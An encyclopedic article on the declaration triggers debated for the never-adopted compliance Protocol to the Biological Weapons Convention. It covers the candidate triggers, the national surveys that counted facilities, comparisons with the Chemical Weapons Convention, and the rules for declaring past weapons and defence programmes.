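# Mandatory declaration triggers in the proposed compliance protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

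## What a declaration trigger is and why negotiators wanted one

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in March 1975 with no system for checking whether its members comply. Between 1995 and 2001, members negotiated a supplement, the Protocol, which would have obliged them to declare their most relevant laboratories, factories and defence programmes to an international organisation. A declaration trigger was a condition that would have made a declaration compulsory. For example, a government would have had to declare any laboratory that worked at a certain level of containment. Delegations argued over the choice of triggers until the talks collapsed, and the Protocol never became law.

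### A ban that depends on purpose

A biological weapons treaty cannot rely on counting items, as a missile treaty can, because the microbes and machinery that a weapons programme needs are also used daily in medicine and industry. Article I of the Convention therefore forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends. It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. In the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), the parties reaffirmed that the ban covers both natural and altered agents that harm people, animals or plants.

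Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador then chairing the Protocol talks, explained in *A Window of Opportunity for the BWC Ad Hoc Group* (1997) that the Convention prohibits any activity with biological agents or toxins that is not for peaceful purposes, and that applying this test requires knowing what a given country, company and facility legitimately needs at a particular time. A culture of a dangerous bacterium is lawful in a laboratory testing a vaccine against it but unlawful in one preparing to use it as a weapon. The Convention gave its members no means of telling which kind of laboratory they were looking at.

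At least one country wanted to settle the matter by listing the prohibited agents, activities and quantities. Tóth reported that many others thought this dangerous, because anything left off the list would start to look permitted. A footnote to the draft in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) for its autumn session records the further objection that, because microorganisms multiply, a stock below any fixed limit could exceed it within hours. Tóth's solution was to leave the ban unchanged and define terms only for the purposes of the Protocol, so that governments would know what to declare. Triggers are rules of this kind, so a vaccine plant that met one would not have been suspect for that reason. A secret weapons laboratory would still have been illegal even if it met none.

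### From voluntary forms to a draft treaty

In 1986 the Convention's Second Review Conference made a modest first attempt to make up for the missing checks. It agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual forms on which states tell one another about certain laboratories, programmes and disease outbreaks. The Third Review Conference extended them in 1991. The commitment was political, and a state that sent in nothing faced no legal penalty.

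The 1991 conference also set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. Tóth chaired its four meetings in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, where the group assessed 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations. The experts concluded in their *Report* (1993) that no single measure could reliably distinguish prohibited from permitted activity, but that some would strengthen the Convention.

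A majority of the parties then called for a special conference, which met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, the body that negotiated the Protocol. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, called for measures that would apply "to all relevant facilities and activities" but also be reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. Nobody had specified which facilities were relevant, and much of the later dispute over triggers was about the meaning of that word.

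The BWC Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995, and for two years its officers gathered proposals in separate papers. In June 1997 a single working draft, the Group's *Rolling text of a protocol to the Convention* (1997), replaced these papers. It was 114 pages long, but by Tóth's count it had language for only two of more than twenty planned articles. By the end of September, all but two articles had language.

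Square brackets appeared throughout this draft, marking words to which some delegation had a reservation. Adjacent brackets held alternative versions, so a state would have had to send its first declaration "not later than [60] [90] days" after the Protocol took effect for it. Brackets around a whole paragraph meant that its inclusion was in doubt. Unbracketed text was not agreed either. Tóth reminded readers that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and the Group issued the entire draft without prejudice to anyone's position.

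The draft had fewer brackets, but several central disputes remained unresolved. On 30 March 2001 Tóth therefore issued a complete draft of his own, the composite text, with a compromise on every open point. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* lists 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices in the 210-page text. The United States rejected the Protocol that July, and the negotiations ended. The parties have since returned to the subject in a new working group, which ended its December 2025 session without an agreed final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

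### What declarations could and could not do

VEREX considered 21 measures and named declarations most often as useful to combine with the others. The evaluation, which Annabelle Duncan of Australia drafted and the group adopted by consensus, defined declarations as mandatory, periodic reporting of information relevant to verifying the Convention.

The experts saw a baseline as the main benefit of declarations. Over the years, declarations would show how a country conducts its microbiology and laboratory safety, and other governments could compare new information with that record. Suppose aerial images or a run of scientific papers pointed to unexplained work at some site. An existing declaration might account for it, or the government concerned could send a short notification. Governments would need to go to the expense of an inspection only if the discrepancy persisted. Declarations would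 also make inspections run better. In two trials, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, inspectors benefited from having declarations beforehand, partly because they could work out in advance what expertise the team needed.

The great weakness of declarations was obvious: "No nation would declare a prohibited activity as such". The VEREX experts assessed them using two terms from medical testing. They rated declarations alone low on sensitivity, the chance of detecting a violation when there is one, and reasonably high on specificity, the chance of raising no alarm when there is no violation.

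A violator would still have had a problem whether it omitted a facility or declared it under a cover story. If another state knew of an omitted facility from other sources, the omission itself would raise concern, as VEREX pointed out. The details of a cover story would have to agree with whatever outsiders could learn. The exact wording of a trigger is important because an omission counts against a government only where the rule plainly required a declaration, and a vague rule gives the government an excuse.

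The experts also foresaw practical problems. Countries that impose Good Manufacturing Practice, the quality rules for drug makers, would already have the necessary data, while countries that hardly regulate their biological industry would struggle to collect it. Companies might refuse to disclose commercial secrets. Publishing the names of staff could expose them to attack by animal-rights activists or terrorists. A badly focused requirement would produce more information than anyone could use. VEREX collected many suggestions about exactly what states should declare and left the choice to others.

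Governments discussed declarations at the 1994 special conference. Brazil wanted them from all facilities that posed a real compliance concern, "and only those". South Africa wanted declarations at the core of any regime, but thought they would do little against proliferation unless someone verified them in some way. Graham Pearson (1997), in *Discriminating Triggers for Mandatory Declarations*, a briefing paper from the University of Bradford, quoted both and argued firmly for selective declarations. If states had to declare every facility of possible relevance, he argued, they would produce an overwhelming amount of information, and no government could be confident that it had found all its own facilities, let alone that others had found theirs. He wanted triggers precise enough to leave no room for doubt, and he thought states were more likely to comply fully with a rule that covered tens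 of facilities in each country than with one that covered hundreds. He openly accepted that some information of possible relevance would go undeclared.

### The trigger and the form

Pearson also insisted on distinguishing the trigger for a declaration from the information the declaration must contain. The trigger determines whether a government has to fill in a form, and the declaration format, which is the form itself, determines what the government must reveal.

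He showed the difference by sorting the existing CBMs into two columns. In the first part of measure A, the trigger is a facility with a maximum-containment laboratory, and the form requires its name, address and sources of finance, the number and size of its containment units, and the general nature of its work. In measure G, the trigger is a facility that provides vaccines licensed for human use, and the form requires only a name, a mailing address and the types of disease covered. The second part of measure A concerns national biological defence programmes, measure B unusual outbreaks of disease, and measure F past offensive and defensive programmes. Measures C, D and E fit the scheme less well because C and D promote publication and scientific contacts and E covers legislation, so they have no condition for a facility to meet. The parties have since amended the forms, and the United Nations'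 *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* no longer include D.

Maximum containment, or BL-4, is the highest level on a four-level scale of laboratory safety. The usual reference for the scale is the World Health Organization's biosafety manual. The precautions increase with the danger of the organisms. At the third level, high containment or BL-3, the 1997 drafts mention controlled access, filtered exhaust air, and air pressure kept lower than outside so that air leaks inwards. BL-4 adds stricter isolation for the most dangerous pathogens, and far fewer laboratories have it. Because the scale measures hazard, a lawful laboratory and an unlawful one could need the same level.

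A delegation that wanted to disclose less could seek changes to either of Pearson's columns. Shortly before the rolling text appeared, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) for its March session contained a draft rule on defence programmes with the words "national" and "biological" in brackets. The brackets left open which kind of programme counted, and the next line left open whether the state had to give a "detailed" or a "brief" description.

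The same fact about a facility could also serve as a trigger or as an item on the declaration form. High containment was a candidate trigger in March 1997, but the draft form for non-defence facilities also included a question about how many rooms a facility had at BL-3 or BL-4. If negotiators dropped a feature from the triggers, declarations could therefore still cover it at facilities that met another trigger.

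### How the conditions fitted together

A stand-alone trigger is one condition that is enough by itself to require a declaration, such as possession of a BL-4 laboratory. A combined trigger requires two or more conditions together. The usual example joins production of microorganisms with work on listed agents, the pathogens and toxins that an annex to the Protocol would have named. This combined trigger covers only facilities that do both, while two stand-alone triggers would cover facilities that do either. A brewery produces microorganisms but does not work with listed agents, and a university group that studies a listed toxin on a small scale does not produce microorganisms, so neither would have to declare under the combined trigger.

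Negotiators could narrow or widen a trigger by adding or removing conditions. The March 1997 draft had three versions of the trigger for listed agents: work with such agents, the same work plus a production capability on site, and both of these plus certain containment features. Each version would have covered no more facilities than the one before it, and probably fewer.

The drafts also distinguished initial declarations from annual ones. A state would have made a single initial declaration soon after the Protocol took effect for it, and would have declared past programmes there. Annual declarations would have covered activities in the previous calendar year. Brugger noted that the composite text would have required the initial declaration within 180 days and the annual one by 30 April.

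Finally, some triggers applied to facilities and others to programmes. The October 1997 draft defined a facility as a combination of buildings, equipment, staff and supporting infrastructure, with bracketed words that would have added an identifiable boundary and a single administration. A programme is a body of work with a common aim, and it may be spread over many facilities, some of them belonging to universities or contractors. On the CBM forms, a state describes the objectives, funding and organisation of a defence programme and indicates how much of the work goes to outside bodies. It then fills in a separate form, with floor areas and staff numbers, for each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the programme. A government can therefore declare a programme in full without filling in a form for every facility where the work is done.

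### The candidate triggers of 1997

After the July 1997 session, the rolling text contained eleven candidate triggers, lettered A to K, which Pearson copied with their brackets. The table paraphrases them. Its third column shows whether a bracket opened before the entry, and its last column gives the confidence-building measure (CBM) that already covered a similar subject.

| | Candidate trigger | Whole entry in brackets? | Related CBM |
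|---|---|---|---|
| A | Current biological defence programmes | Yes | A, part 2 |
| B | Facilities taking part in those programmes | Yes | A, part 2 |
| C | Past offensive and defensive programmes | No | F |
| D | Vaccine production | No | G |
| E | Production of plant inoculants or biocontrol agents (organisms used to treat crops or control pests) at facilities with plant quarantine capacity | Yes | None |
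| F | High-containment or maximum-containment facilities | Yes | A, part 1 (BL-4 only) |
| G | Facilities working with listed agents | Yes | None |
| H | Other production facilities, not working with listed agents | Yes | None |
| I | Other relevant facilities, not working with listed agents | Yes | None |
| J | Transfers | Yes | None |
| K | Outbreaks of disease or epidemics | Yes | B |

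## How many facilities each trigger would catch

By the summer of 1997 the negotiators had eleven candidate triggers and some evidence of how many facilities several of them would catch. Between November 1995 and July 1997, nine countries used questionnaires to find out how many of their own laboratories and factories they would have to declare under each trigger tested. Some triggers would catch one or two sites in a country, while others would catch several hundred, many of them of little relevance to biological weapons.

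### The tests of a good trigger

In July 1996 the BWC Ad Hoc Group attached a discussion paper on declarations to the report of its fourth session. According to the paper, states could be required to declare things "of clear relevance" to compliance, but they should leave out irrelevant material to avoid information overload. The requirements also had to be precise and to respect national security and commercial secrets. A good trigger therefore had to identify relevant sites, produce a manageable number of declarations, and be worded so that different officials would apply it the same way.

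Negotiators found it hard to write a trigger that caught only relevant factories. Some delegations wanted to cover plants with the scale and skill to grow microorganisms in significant quantities, even if they had no link to a defence programme. A trigger based on production alone would also have covered food processors and makers of detergent additives, whose declarations would have contained little information about weapons.

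High containment, or BL-3, was a familiar term, but officials could disagree about which laboratories it covered. National practice did not always follow the World Health Organization's manual. Many countries did not require such laboratories to hold a licence, so their governments had no register of them. Some laboratories met the standard only for short periods, so whether they counted could depend on when an official visited. The phrase "work with" a listed agent was also unclear. It might mean producing the agent, modifying it or merely examining its structure, and it might or might not cover hospital laboratories that only diagnose disease.

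Alan Zelicoff of Sandia National Laboratories met the same difficulty when he studied laboratories that the US Department of Energy funds. In *Survey of DOE Facilities* (1996), he put their biotechnology work at about $350 million for the 1994 financial year, and noted that the broadest definition of biotechnology would raise the figure for the same work to $450 million.

Pearson and Dando (1999), in *The Emerging Protocol*, turned the Group's mandate into a list of criteria for judging the Protocol. Two of these criteria conflict, because triggers wide enough to cover all relevant facilities make it harder to keep intrusion to a minimum. Negotiators could not settle how wide the triggers should be without knowing how many sites each proposal would include and exclude.

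### Tens of facilities or hundreds

Pearson wanted each country to declare tens of facilities, not hundreds, so that governments could trust the lists to be complete. An official can check a list of forty sites against licences, company registers and personal knowledge. With several hundred sites, many of them small university groups, the official would probably miss some. A foreign government that noticed a missing site could not easily tell whether it had been left out by mistake or deliberately hidden.

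The number of declarations also determined what an international organisation could do with them. In *The Emerging Protocol*, Pearson (1999) assumed 10 or 50 declarations from each state, for a worldwide total of 1,400 or 7,000. He expected the organisation to have about 200 staff, including 70 inspectors, and a budget of around $30 million, and to carry out about 100 visits and investigations a year. If each declaration covered one facility and every visit or investigation went to a declared site, inspectors would have reached about 7 per cent of the sites each year at the lower total and 1.4 per cent at the higher. If the typical state had declared several hundred facilities, a visit would have been too unlikely to worry anyone.

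A short list leaves out more facilities, so a government planning a violation could read the triggers and put the work somewhere they did not cover. Pearson accepted this drawback. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty, who faced much the same choice a few years earlier, had chosen broader coverage for one large class of factories.

### What the chemical talks had shown

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules, and requires states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts of them. Detlef Maennig, an industrial chemist who chaired a German chemical industry working group on arms control, recalled in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2008) that negotiators agreed early to group facilities that handled known weapons agents and their ingredients by risk.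 He said they found it much harder to deal with all the other plants that might one day make such chemicals.

Delegations proposed to select these plants by the type of chemical process they used, the toxicity of their products or the equipment they had installed. According to Maennig, nobody could reasonably write any of these criteria into a treaty and apply them. Companies became more closely involved after a conference between governments and industry in Canberra in 1989. They objected that ranking plants by "risk", "capability" or "convertibility" would create an enormous burden and great uncertainty, because all three were largely matters of judgement. One official could call almost any flexible plant convertible, and another could just as reasonably say that the conversion would take too long to matter.

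The Chemical Weapons Convention eventually required governments to list any site that makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals, with some exemptions and a lower limit for certain compounds. The form asks for very little information about these sites. Two officials can apply this rule the same way, but it covers many sites. By 2008 the treaty's inspectors had 4,533 of these "other" plants to cover, along with 28, 165 and 434 plants under Schedules 1, 2 and 3, and could make about 200 inspections a year. Pearson reported that the plan for 2000 had been to inspect six of an expected 5,500 such sites.

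Some governments later wanted extra questions on the form so that inspectors could pick out the more relevant plants. Maennig opposed this because he expected more questions to produce more mistakes, and about 10 per cent of inspections at the other plants were already failing because of incorrect declarations. He wrote in a personal capacity, but his industry had an interest in short forms. The 10 per cent figure is harder to discount, since it came from the treaty organisation's declarations staff.

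He also made a case for long lists that directly contradicts Pearson's. He argued that any plant can be converted to weapons work if a government has the will, money and expertise, so no site is inherently more relevant than another. A bare list of every plant still gives inspectors the right to visit any of them and look around, and it makes a chemical plant that is missing from the list stand out.

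Maennig's argument works well for chemicals but is hard to apply to biology. The chemical list starts at 200 tonnes, but biology has no comparable threshold because a culture can outgrow a fixed limit within hours. A list of every site that could grow a dangerous microorganism would have included even small teaching laboratories. The Protocol's negotiators therefore had to define the triggers by type of work and type of building, which brought back the problems of judgement that the chemical companies had complained about.

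The chemical treaty also shows how far off official forecasts can be. In the 1998 budget for the treaty's organisation, officials assumed that states would declare between 6,000 and 15,000 of the other plant sites. According to Pearson, the total at the end of that year was 3,506, partly because 35 of the 121 member states had not yet submitted their first declarations. The size of a country's declaration also depends on whether sites or plants are counted. The United Kingdom declared 154 chemical sites, which contained 577 plants.

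The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention gathered a lot of data before they settled their rules. Robert Mathews, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, recalled in *Approaching an "End-Game" in the Negotiation of the BWC Protocol* that most participating and observer countries had surveyed their relevant chemicals after Germany proposed doing so in April 1988. Industry associations and independent study groups carried out more surveys. Mathews thought the surveys had helped in drafting the treaty.

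### Nine countries count their facilities

Five surveys had been done for biology by mid-1997, and Pearson compiled their results that year. Canada and the Netherlands reported theirs to the Ad Hoc Group's session of November and December 1995. Canada's *Discussion paper on declarations* (1995) considered six conditions: containment level, military microbiology, work with aerosols, work with listed agents, production, and genetic engineering. The military microbiology condition applied to one military facility and 19 non-military ones, and the production condition applied to 30 facilities. Canada doubted that containment or aerosol work would make good triggers, and suggested covering them in the declaration forms for military and production sites instead.

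The Dutch tested almost the same conditions and added equipment as another. They found one facility doing military work and no maximum-containment (BL-4) laboratories, and thought either condition might work as a trigger by itself. Each of the other conditions alone would probably have caught too many irrelevant sites. They recommended four pairs of conditions, each combining production or aerosol work with either listed agents or a level of containment. For production combined with listed agents, they counted four facilities working with human or animal agents and two working with plant pathogens.

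The United Kingdom reported in July 1996 that a BL-3 trigger would have caught hundreds of British facilities. Ninety facilities worked with listed agents, 170 carried out genetic modification, more than 170 produced microorganisms in some way and 17 worked with aerosols. The British paper gave no number for defence work and drew no conclusions about which triggers were best, but it noted that many of the production and genetic modification sites had little relevance to the Convention.

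Italy's *National survey in the microbiological activities* (March 1997) counted the facilities that met each of seven conditions. Only one facility met the condition for vectors, the insects and other animals that carry disease. Italy then proposed seven triggers. Defence work and BL-4 would each have required a declaration on its own, and the other five triggers were combinations of listed agents, production, containment, genetic manipulation and aerosol work. Italy would have declared 40 facilities under these triggers.

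In July 1997, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden reported on a joint trial of eleven triggers. Fifty facilities met at least one trigger, which the five governments considered a fairly limited number. They also had facilities fill in a draft declaration form to judge how useful the answers would be, and thought that the completed forms gave a general picture of each country's relevant science and production.

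The table sets out the counts that Pearson reported. A dash means that he gave no number for that condition.

| Condition | Canada, 1995 | Netherlands, 1995 | United Kingdom, 1996 | Italy, 1997 | Five Nordic countries, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or military work | 20 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Maximum containment (BL-4) | – | 0 | – | 3 | – |
| High containment (BL-3) | – | – | Hundreds | 20 | – |
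| Work with listed agents | About 750 | – | 90 | 44 | 49, including some genetic modification |
| Genetic modification | 600–700 | – | 170 | 21 | Counted with listed agents |
| Production | 30 | – | Over 170 | 55 | 40, for one type of production |
| Work with aerosols | – | – | 17 | 1 | – |
| Listed agents and production together | – | 4 human or animal, 2 plant | – | 17 | – |
| Total under the preferred or tested set | 30–50 | "Tens" | – | 40 | 50 |

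Pearson relied on the bottom row, which supports his argument fairly well. The Dutch entry is less firm than the others because he put it in brackets and gave no figure.

The counts in the other rows are less consistent between countries. The United Kingdom had about twice as many people as Canada, yet it counted 90 facilities working with listed agents, while Canada counted 750. For production the difference went the other way, with more than 170 British sites and 30 Canadian ones. Real differences between the two countries' industries can hardly explain both gaps. More likely, the questionnaires defined the conditions differently or reached different kinds of laboratory, so the wording failed what was in effect a trial of the wording test.

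### Canada's 750 and the Nordic 49

A plausible trigger applied by itself could catch a large number of facilities. In Canada, about 750 facilities worked with listed agents, which seems the natural trigger for a biological weapons treaty, and a genetic engineering trigger would have caught 600 to 700. By comparison, the whole world had declared no more than 692 sites under the second and third schedules of the chemical treaty at the end of 1998, fewer than the listed-agents trigger alone would have caught in Canada.

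Canada kept military microbiology as a stand-alone trigger and counted the other activities only where a site also worked with listed agents. This would have cut the number of declared sites from 750 to between 30 and 50. The military trigger accounted for 20 of these, so the combinations can have added only about 10 to 30. Canada evidently saw little loss in leaving the other sites undeclared.

In the Nordic trial, one trigger caught 49 of the 50 facilities. It covered facilities that worked with listed agents or used genetic modification to change an organism's ability to cause disease, but excluded laboratories that did only diagnosis. The other ten triggers, which included vaccine production, antibiotic production, two levels of containment and defence work, together added one facility.

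Judged only by the count, most of the eleven triggers were unnecessary, but overlapping triggers could keep a site covered if a government disputed one of them. If it argued that its research did not amount to "work with" an agent, the same site might still have to declare because it made vaccines. The overlap also depends on which institutions took part. If the questionnaires went mainly to institutions already known to handle pathogens, that would help explain why nearly all the participants handled them.

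The Nordic countries together had a population not far below Canada's, but their main trigger caught 49 facilities while Canada's caught 750. The Nordic countries excluded purely diagnostic laboratories, which may explain much of the difference, because hospitals and public health services routinely handle dangerous microbes. If so, that one exception reduced the count about as much as Canada's combinations did. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same questionnaire in both places.

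### The case for combining conditions

Italy's figures show how much a combined trigger could shorten the list. In Italy, 44 facilities worked with listed agents, 17 of which also had a production capability, and 55 facilities produced microorganisms. If those 17 were among the 55, two stand-alone triggers would have covered 82 facilities (44 plus 55, less the 17 counted twice), while one combined trigger would have covered 17.

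Combining triggers should also make the declared sites more relevant. A weapons programme needs both a harmful agent and a way to produce it in quantity, so a site with both is closer to that capability than a site with only one. Italy considered listed agents of little relevance as a trigger on their own, but more significant when a site also had a production capability or did genetic manipulation. Pearson found broadly the same pattern across the surveys. Defence work and BL-4 generally stood alone as triggers, because few sites met them and those sites were clearly relevant. The other triggers were combined in several ways, including production with work on listed agents.

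Requiring facilities to meet two conditions reduces the count less when many facilities meet both, and the Nordic figures show that the reduction may be small. Of the 50 Nordic facilities, 40 made microbial products of one general type by fermentation in closed systems and 49 met the main trigger, so at least 39 met both conditions. A rule requiring both would have excluded at most 11 of the 50.

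Italy's full set of seven triggers would have caught 40 facilities, only four fewer than listed agents alone. The set may still have been better, because it would have brought in different facilities, such as high-containment producers that handled no listed agents. But because either number was manageable, the Italian case for the set has to rest on the relevance of the facilities it would have caught.

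Governments could also shorten a list by naming particular products. The United Kingdom counted more than 170 sites under a general production trigger, but only 62 that made vaccines, antibiotics, medicines by fermentation, biological pesticides, or protein for animal feed and similar uses. A product name is also easier for an official to apply than a word like "relevant", because a company knows whether it makes antibiotics.

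Combining conditions does not clarify vague wording. If officials disagree about what "work with" means, they will disagree just as much when the rule also mentions production, and a government that wants to avoid declaring a site can then dispute both phrases. The 1996 discussion paper of the BWC Ad Hoc Group noted that even genetic modification limited to listed agents might be difficult to define precisely.

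A combination also leaves out sites with only half of the capability. Pearson was concerned about production plants that did not work with listed agents but had good containment around their equipment, since their owners could switch them to producing such agents quite quickly. He wanted the countries that had already done surveys to count these plants in their existing data.

### What the questionnaires could not measure

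All of these counts came from voluntary questionnaires, so they omit any laboratory that did not reply. Pearson's summaries give no response rates, so the size of the undercount is unknown. A site with something to hide would have had good reason not to reply, or to describe itself as an ordinary research institute.

The governments also decided for themselves which facilities were relevant. British officials described many genetic modification sites as having low relevance. Their expert opinion was probably right, but their government would later have had to collect the declaration forms, and British companies would have had to fill them in. No survey began with an agreed definition of relevance that outsiders could use to check such judgements.

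Every country in the table was rich, and all but Canada were in western or northern Europe. Pearson thought developing countries were unlikely to have as many facilities to declare. That may be true of most of them, but it was a guess, and it bore on a dispute between developed and developing states over who would have to declare most. He recommended that Brazil, India, South Africa, Russia and the United States carry out similar surveys. Nobody had published a national count by trigger for Russia or the United States, which had run the largest biological weapons programmes of the Cold War.

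The nearest American equivalent was Zelicoff's study of February 1996, which covered mainly unclassified work at eight national laboratories and one other facility, all funded by the Department of Energy. Experts at each site graded how much trouble each of the 21 measures considered by VEREX would cause. Most thought that declarations and other off-site measures would be easy to tolerate, although removing commercial secrets from documents might be expensive. They were far more worried about inspections. The grades are useful evidence about burden, but not about how many American facilities any given trigger would have caught, and none of the sites was part of the US biological defence programme.

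Little had improved by March 2000, when Mathews wrote that apparently only a few BWC states had surveyed their biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries and reported the results. None of them seems to have been a developing country. He asked as many states as possible to run surveys using the triggers then in the rolling text, to learn which were most useful alone and which in combination. He pointed out that the annual CBM forms already contained much of the information, so the surveys need not have been much work. He hoped the negotiations could finish by the end of that year, but states were still arguing over the triggers, and most had not measured how these would affect their own facilities.

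More surveys of the same kind would have given better estimates of the burden, but not of how many violations the triggers might catch. Pearson and Dando acknowledged that no list of agents could be comprehensive, and that a violator might use material from a facility outside the scope of the declarations. A trigger that catches 40 sites in a country might cover every important one or miss the only one that matters. Testing for this would have meant checking known weapons facilities from the past against the proposed rules.

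A government could at least have checked whether its own list of facilities was complete. *The BTWC Protocol Implementation* (Pearson, 1998) pointed out that British employers already had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, at least 30 days before first using many human pathogens. The regulator's specialist inspectors aimed to visit every facility working with the most dangerous group once a year, and those working with the next group once every three years. Almost all the human pathogens then on the Protocol's draft list belonged to these two groups. If the regulator had also collected the declarations, it could have compared them with its own records and noticed a missing laboratory. Its records were weaker for animal and plant diseases that do not endanger people, and Pearson thought those facilities would need separate arrangements.

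## Past weapons and defence programmes

The trigger for past programmes depended on a government's own history, whereas most of the other proposed triggers depended on what a laboratory or factory had done in the previous calendar year. Each state would have had to declare, soon after the Protocol took effect for it, whether it had run a biological weapons programme during a set period, and whether it had worked on defences against such weapons.

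Old weapons programmes leave behind trained people, buildings, test ranges and sometimes stocks of agent, so a country that has made these weapons could probably make them again sooner than one starting from nothing. Other governments could also judge its present defence work better if they knew which earlier programmes it grew out of. One declaration was enough because a new one each April would have repeated the same history.

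The negotiators had a model in Form F, the confidence-building measure on past programmes. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as a declaration of offensive and defensive research and development since 1 January 1946. The United Kingdom's *Declarations* (1997), a working paper, proposed a version for the Protocol. The draft that the BWC Ad Hoc Group issued in March 1997 contained a similar form. On it, a state would have given the date on which the Convention took effect for it, stated whether it had done offensive work and whether it had done defensive work, and added dates and a summary for each type it declared.

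The same draft had bracketed words excusing any state that had already supplied the information under the CBMs. The exemption would have saved some paperwork, but it would also have let a government meet a legal duty with a voluntary return that nobody had checked. The words were still there in January 1999 but had gone from the paragraph on past programmes by August 2000.

### Where the history should begin

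In March 1997 the only starting date in the draft protocol was 1 January 1946, in brackets. By January 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft had three bracketed dates: 17 June 1925, 1 January 1946 and 26 March 1975. The brackets do not show which delegations wanted each date.

The earliest start date is 1925, when states signed the Geneva Protocol, the Convention's forerunner. AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* explains that the treaty bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development, production or storage, a gap that the Convention later closed for biological weapons. A 1925 start would have covered the programmes of the Second World War, above all Japan's, whose army experimented on prisoners and spread disease in occupied China. The practical case for going back so far was weak because anyone who had worked in a programme that ended in 1945 would have been in their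 mid-seventies or older by 2001, and many of the records were gone. But a later start would have let Japan leave out the worst known use of biological weapons in modern war.

A 1946 start date would have excluded the wartime programmes but covered those of the Cold War. It also matched the start date in Form F, so governments that had filled in that form honestly would already have gathered most of the information they needed to declare.

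Starting declarations in 1975, when the Convention entered into force, would have excluded every programme that the founding members had lawfully run and closed beforehand, including the American one, which President Nixon ended in 1969. The only offensive work left for a founding member to declare would have been work that the Convention already prohibited, so declaring it would have meant admitting a breach.

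For past defence work, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft offered a wider range of start dates than for past weapons programmes. The options ran from 1946 to as late as five years before a state's first annual declaration. A short period was easier to justify for defence work because it is lawful and some states had decades of it to summarise.

### More than research and development

Form F covers only past "research and development" programmes, as did the March 1997 draft. A government could have left out the later stages of a weapons programme (field tests, factory production, filling munitions, storage and perhaps use) by arguing that they were not research or development.

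The draft form partly made up for the narrow trigger by requiring a state that admitted to an offensive programme to indicate whether the work had extended to production, testing, weaponization, stockpiling and destruction. But a state would have reached those questions only after admitting to research and development, so one that had obtained finished weapons from an ally could have answered no at the start and skipped them.

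By July 1997 the words "testing and production" had appeared in brackets. Pearson thought this was an improvement but wanted to delete "research and development" as well, so that states would declare "past offensive and/or defensive programmes". His wording was safer because "testing and production" omits stockpiling and use, which might then have seemed exempt.

The January 1999 draft had a longer alternative that used the Convention's own verbs. A state would have declared whether it had developed, produced, stockpiled or otherwise acquired or retained biological weapons, and whether it had used them. "Otherwise acquired" would have covered weapons obtained from an ally. Another bracketed sentence would have required the state to list every participating facility and test range that it had since converted, dismantled or destroyed. The wording on defensive programmes stayed narrower, covering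 work meant directly to protect people, animals or plants. This would have left out much general medical research with some defensive value.

### The chairman's compromise

Tóth chose one set of dates for the composite text. According to both *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) and Brugger's summary, states would have declared offensive programmes and activities from 1 January 1946 until the Convention entered into force for them, and defensive ones from the ten years before the Protocol entered into force for them. Declarations were no longer limited to research and development, and adding "activities" to "programmes" made it harder for a government to argue that a few scattered projects were not a programme.

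States would have had to declare offensive work in more detail for the ten years before the Convention took effect. According to Brugger, a state would have given information on facilities that had produced agents for weapons or stockpiles during that decade, and reported any use. For the United States, the decade began in March 1965 and so included the last few years of its offensive programme. The United Kingdom had given up offensive work in the 1950s, so it would have had to provide only the general account.

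States that joined the Convention later would have had to cover a longer period. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production and stockpiling*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty's members, lists Argentina as joining in November 1979 and Albania in June 1992. Albania would have had to account for 46 years, compared with 29 for a founding member.

A state would also have had to report, within a fixed time, any information about past offensive programmes that it discovered later. The August 2000 draft had set the limit at 180 days from discovery and applied the duty to defensive work as well. This suited countries where an archive opens or a government falls, because new ministers could correct the record without having to claim they had known all along. However, the duty depended on governments being willing to recognise relevant information in their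 own files.

Pearson and his co-authors found one error, a heading that did not match the paragraph below it on offensive programmes. They recommended changing the heading to refer to the Convention's entry into force. The old heading was probably left over from an earlier version, because in August 2000 the declaration period for offensive work ran until the Protocol's entry into force. For a founding member of the Convention, that made the period at least 25 years longer.

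### The years after a state joined

The August 2000 draft would have required the most detail about the years that the composite text left out. A state would have had to fill in an additional form if its offensive programme had continued after 26 March 1975, or if it had not destroyed or converted the programme's products by 26 December 1975. The official in charge of this part of the talks suggested that the form should identify the facilities involved. The December date comes from Article II of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development Production and Stockpiling* (1972), which gave members nine months to get rid of whatever the treaty banned. In the composite text, seven months after the draft, the declaration period for offensive work ended on the day a state joined the Convention.

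The Soviet Union ratified the Convention on 26 March 1975, according to a memorandum by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, and then greatly expanded its weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Russia later said the programme ended in March 1992. Under the composite text, Russia would have had to declare the programme's activities in the 29 years before ratification but could have left out the 17 years that followed.

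South Africa ratified the Convention in November 1975. Its secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, began in 1981, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission later heard evidence that the programme's scientists had supplied poisons and cultures for assassinations. All of this fell outside the period for which the protocol would have required states to declare past offensive work. The duty to report later discoveries would not have covered it either, because that duty applied only to information that belonged in the original declaration.

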